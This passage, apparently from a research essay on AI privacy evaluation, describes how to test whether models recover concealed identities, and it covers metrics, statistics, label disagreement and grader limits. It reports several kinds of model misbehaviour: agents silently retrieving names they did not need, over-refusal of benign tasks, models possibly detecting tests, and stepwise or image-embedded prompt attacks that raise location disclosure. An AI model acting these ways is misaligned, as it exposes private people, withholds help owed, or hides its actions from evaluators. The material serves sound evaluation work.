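*PrivacyPeek* comes closest to combining the two, but only for files that an agent could simply leave closed.

### A test that changes one fact at a time

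A test for this question could vary five things:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Concealment | A box over text, a blurred face, a worn mask, a pseudonym |
| Hidden content | The material is enough to determine it, or isn't |
| Concealed person | A private person, an official in a public role, the requester |
| Requester | The concealer, someone with a claim to know, a curious outsider |
| Purpose | Needs the real identity, or doesn't |

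This gives 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144 combinations, and testers would drop those that make no sense. Each kind of concealment can take either value in the second row. The box can cover live text or deleted text, and the pseudonymous author may or may not have a matching public profile. For the mask, the user may or may not supply photographs of a few candidates. For faces, *Privacy Blur* offers several strengths of concealment, including a grid of four by four squares with added noise, a single average colour for the whole face, and a black square.

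Testers should write the requests in matched pairs, as for training, but with new material so that a model can't pass by relying on memorized training examples. They can follow the instructions in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), which keep the action, sentence type and approximate length the same, change only the reason for refusing, and forbid adding urgency or tactics to the harmful version. Otherwise a model could pass by detecting more sinister wording in the harmful requests.

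All the people in the tests should be synthetic. Testers could invent a town with a newspaper, a hospital and a few hundred residents, generate their faces, and give the agent a closed set of web pages to search. The agent could then identify people without exposing anyone real, and the testers would know every right answer. Someone could still use the material to practise on real targets. *VETO* (2026), which tests image editing on synthetic people, addresses this with a licence that forbids using its instructions on pictures of real people.

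Testing with invented people also has drawbacks. As with the woman in the Guardian's hijab tests, a model can't recall them from its training data, so the test would understate the risk to people who appear in that data. The model might also infer that it is being tested.

### Measures and a worked example

One score can't describe the result, because the possible mistakes harm different people. Four measures would cover most of them:

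- Wrongful disclosure is the share of cases calling for protection in which the reply reveals the hidden content, or describes the person well enough for someone to find them.
- Over-refusal is the share of cases deserving help in which the model withholds it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) defines it as refusing a benign task however sensitive the underlying content is, so declining to translate a redacted court ruling would count.
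- Invention presented as fact is the share of cases with undetermined content in which the model supplies that content as if it were real.
- Silent retrieval is the share of cases calling for protection in which the agent finds the identity but leaves it out of the reply. The search logs from AgentDoxx show why testers need to look beyond the answer.

Suppose a test has 300 requests. In 100, the model could expose someone and shouldn't. In another 100, it should help fully. In the last 100, the material doesn't contain enough information to recover the hidden content, and the model should say so. Half the requests in each group contain a word such as "unblur" or "redacted". The table shows three invented models.

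| | Refuses everything | Reacts to keywords | Uses context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful disclosure | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| Over-refusal | 100% | 50% | 8% |
| Invention presented as fact | 0% | 50% | 4% |
| Silent retrieval | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Right reply, all 300 requests | 33% | 33% | 94% |

The model that refuses everything has the best score on three of the four measures but helps nobody. The model that reacts to keywords gets the same overall score even though it exposes 50 people, so the overall score shouldn't appear alone. A bare refusal doesn't count as a correct reply in the last group because it leaves the requester thinking the content might be recoverable.

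In 30 cases, the model that uses context found a name it didn't need to look for, a fault that its replies don't show. If those cases counted as failures, its overall score would fall from 94% to 84%.

Existing over-refusal tests won't fill this gap. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the classic tests are nearly saturated, so they barely distinguish current models.

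### What no failures in 100 trials means

If a model exposes nobody in 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3% and n = 100, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such trials, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero.

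The usual formula for a margin of error hides this problem:

1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the failure rate observed in the test. When p̂ = 0, the margin is also zero, even though the true failure rate may be higher. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for small tests, including the Wilson interval, which still has a width above zero when p̂ = 0.

In InferLink, GPT-5 made no links in one group of 20 ordinary requests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. A test with 144 combinations would need 14,400 trials to show that the failure rate in each is no more than 3%. Concentrating on the combinations where a failure would do most harm, such as an outsider asking for an abuse victim's name, would take fewer trials.

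The trials also have to be independent. Asking about the same file in 100 ways gives much less information than asking about 100 files, because a model that misreads the file once will probably misread it again.

### Rewording and follow-up questions

Rewording is still worth testing, since a persistent user will try it. If each wording has a 5% chance of getting a model to reveal a name, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one disclosure in ten wordings is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. Testers should report this cumulative rate along with the rate for a single attempt.

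Ruixin Yang and colleagues also tested follow-up questions. They asked for a photograph's location directly, then in steps from the country down to the exact place, and finally with a hostile prompt hidden in a second image. The table shows how often the model named an exact place when people had judged that the photographer didn't take the picture to show its location.

| Model | One direct question | Step by step | Hostile prompt |
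|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 91.8% | 96.4% |
| o3 | 34.7% | 97.2% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.4% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

A test with only direct questions and obvious attacks would have made o3 look fairly cautious. Ordinary follow-up questions, which a user might ask innocently, led it to reveal almost everything. To test requests to undo concealment, a tester could similarly ask for the blurred woman's approximate age, then her employer, then who else works there.

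Testers should also run each case both as a chat and as an agent task. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models refused fewer privacy violations when they acted through tools, though the size of the drop varied.

### When people disagree about the right answer

A test needs correct answers to score against, and in privacy the correct answers are often debatable. Tamber and colleagues found odd labels in two popular tests. When they recreated the labels for CIMemories, which covers agents with long memories, the labelling model marked the fact that an employee had missed no work "since becoming sober" as necessary to share in her performance review. In a PrivacyLens case, a woman emails a fertility clinic the details it needs for her consultation. The labels count her partner's relevant medical history as sensitive, so an agent can score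 well only by ignoring her request.

Such choices may help explain why scores differ so much between tests. GPT-5.5 leaked something in 39.8% of PrivacyLens cases, but disclosed only 2.6% of the items that CIMemories counts as private.

Human labels have limits as well. In the data Tamber and colleagues collected, pairs of people agreed 75.8% of the time on whether an answer left out something necessary. They marked only 16.5% of answers that way, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree

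0.165² + 0.835² ≈ 72%

of the time. Judgements about what an answer should have included are therefore shakier than the raw agreement suggests, which makes over-refusal hard to score in borderline cases.

Detailed guidelines can help labellers agree. The people who labelled photographs for Ruixin Yang and colleagues agreed well after training, but their guidelines had already settled some hard questions. For example, the default was to withhold the location of protests. This kind of agreement shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but it doesn't show whether the rule is right.

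To test decisions about undoing concealment, testers could have abuse survivors, reporters, archivists and lawyers label the same cases, then score models only on cases where a large majority agrees. They could publish the disputed cases along with how the labelers voted. Readers could then inspect a model's answer to a disputed case, such as whether to name a recruiter who was also a victim, but it wouldn't count as a pass or a failure.

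### The limits of automated graders

Thousands of replies are too many for people to read, so most tests use another model as the grader. A standard grader can miss the most important distinction here, which is whether the reply recovered real information or invented it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) includes a typical grading prompt, under which the grader judges only whether the reply fulfilled the request, "not whether the content is accurate". A grader following this prompt would put an invented face and a correctly recovered name in the same category.

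Small grading errors also matter when failures are rare. The grader in the location study matched human judgement about 96% of the time. If ten of 1,000 replies expose someone, and a grader misjudges 4% of those and 4% of the harmless ones, it will flag nearly all ten along with about 40 harmless replies. The measured failure rate will then be about 5% instead of 1%. People should therefore check every flagged reply and a sample of the others.

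Using two graders helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. In the door-in-the-face study, two OpenAI models agreed on 92.0% of prompts when they classified what a cooperative answer would provide. Two models from different companies agreed on 75.9% of a smaller, different set of prompts. Because the prompts differed, the choice of graders doesn't explain the whole gap, but agreement between models from the same company is weak evidence that both are right.

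Graders may also refuse to judge some replies. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, two graders agreed on 95.2% of the replies that both judged, but the second left some ungraded for safety reasons. In a test about victims whose identities are hidden, the ungraded replies would probably be those in the most sensitive cases.

Synthetic people make part of the grading easier, because the testers know the hidden name and a program can search each reply for it. To catch descriptions that identify someone without a name, testers could give only the reply to a separate agent and see whether it can find the person in the invented town. For faces, *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of protection against malicious edits, uses a prompt that has the grader judge whether two pictures show the same person, with the option to answer that this is impossible to determine. But when a black square has replaced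 the face, the score for inventing a face shouldn't depend on how closely the result resembles the real person.
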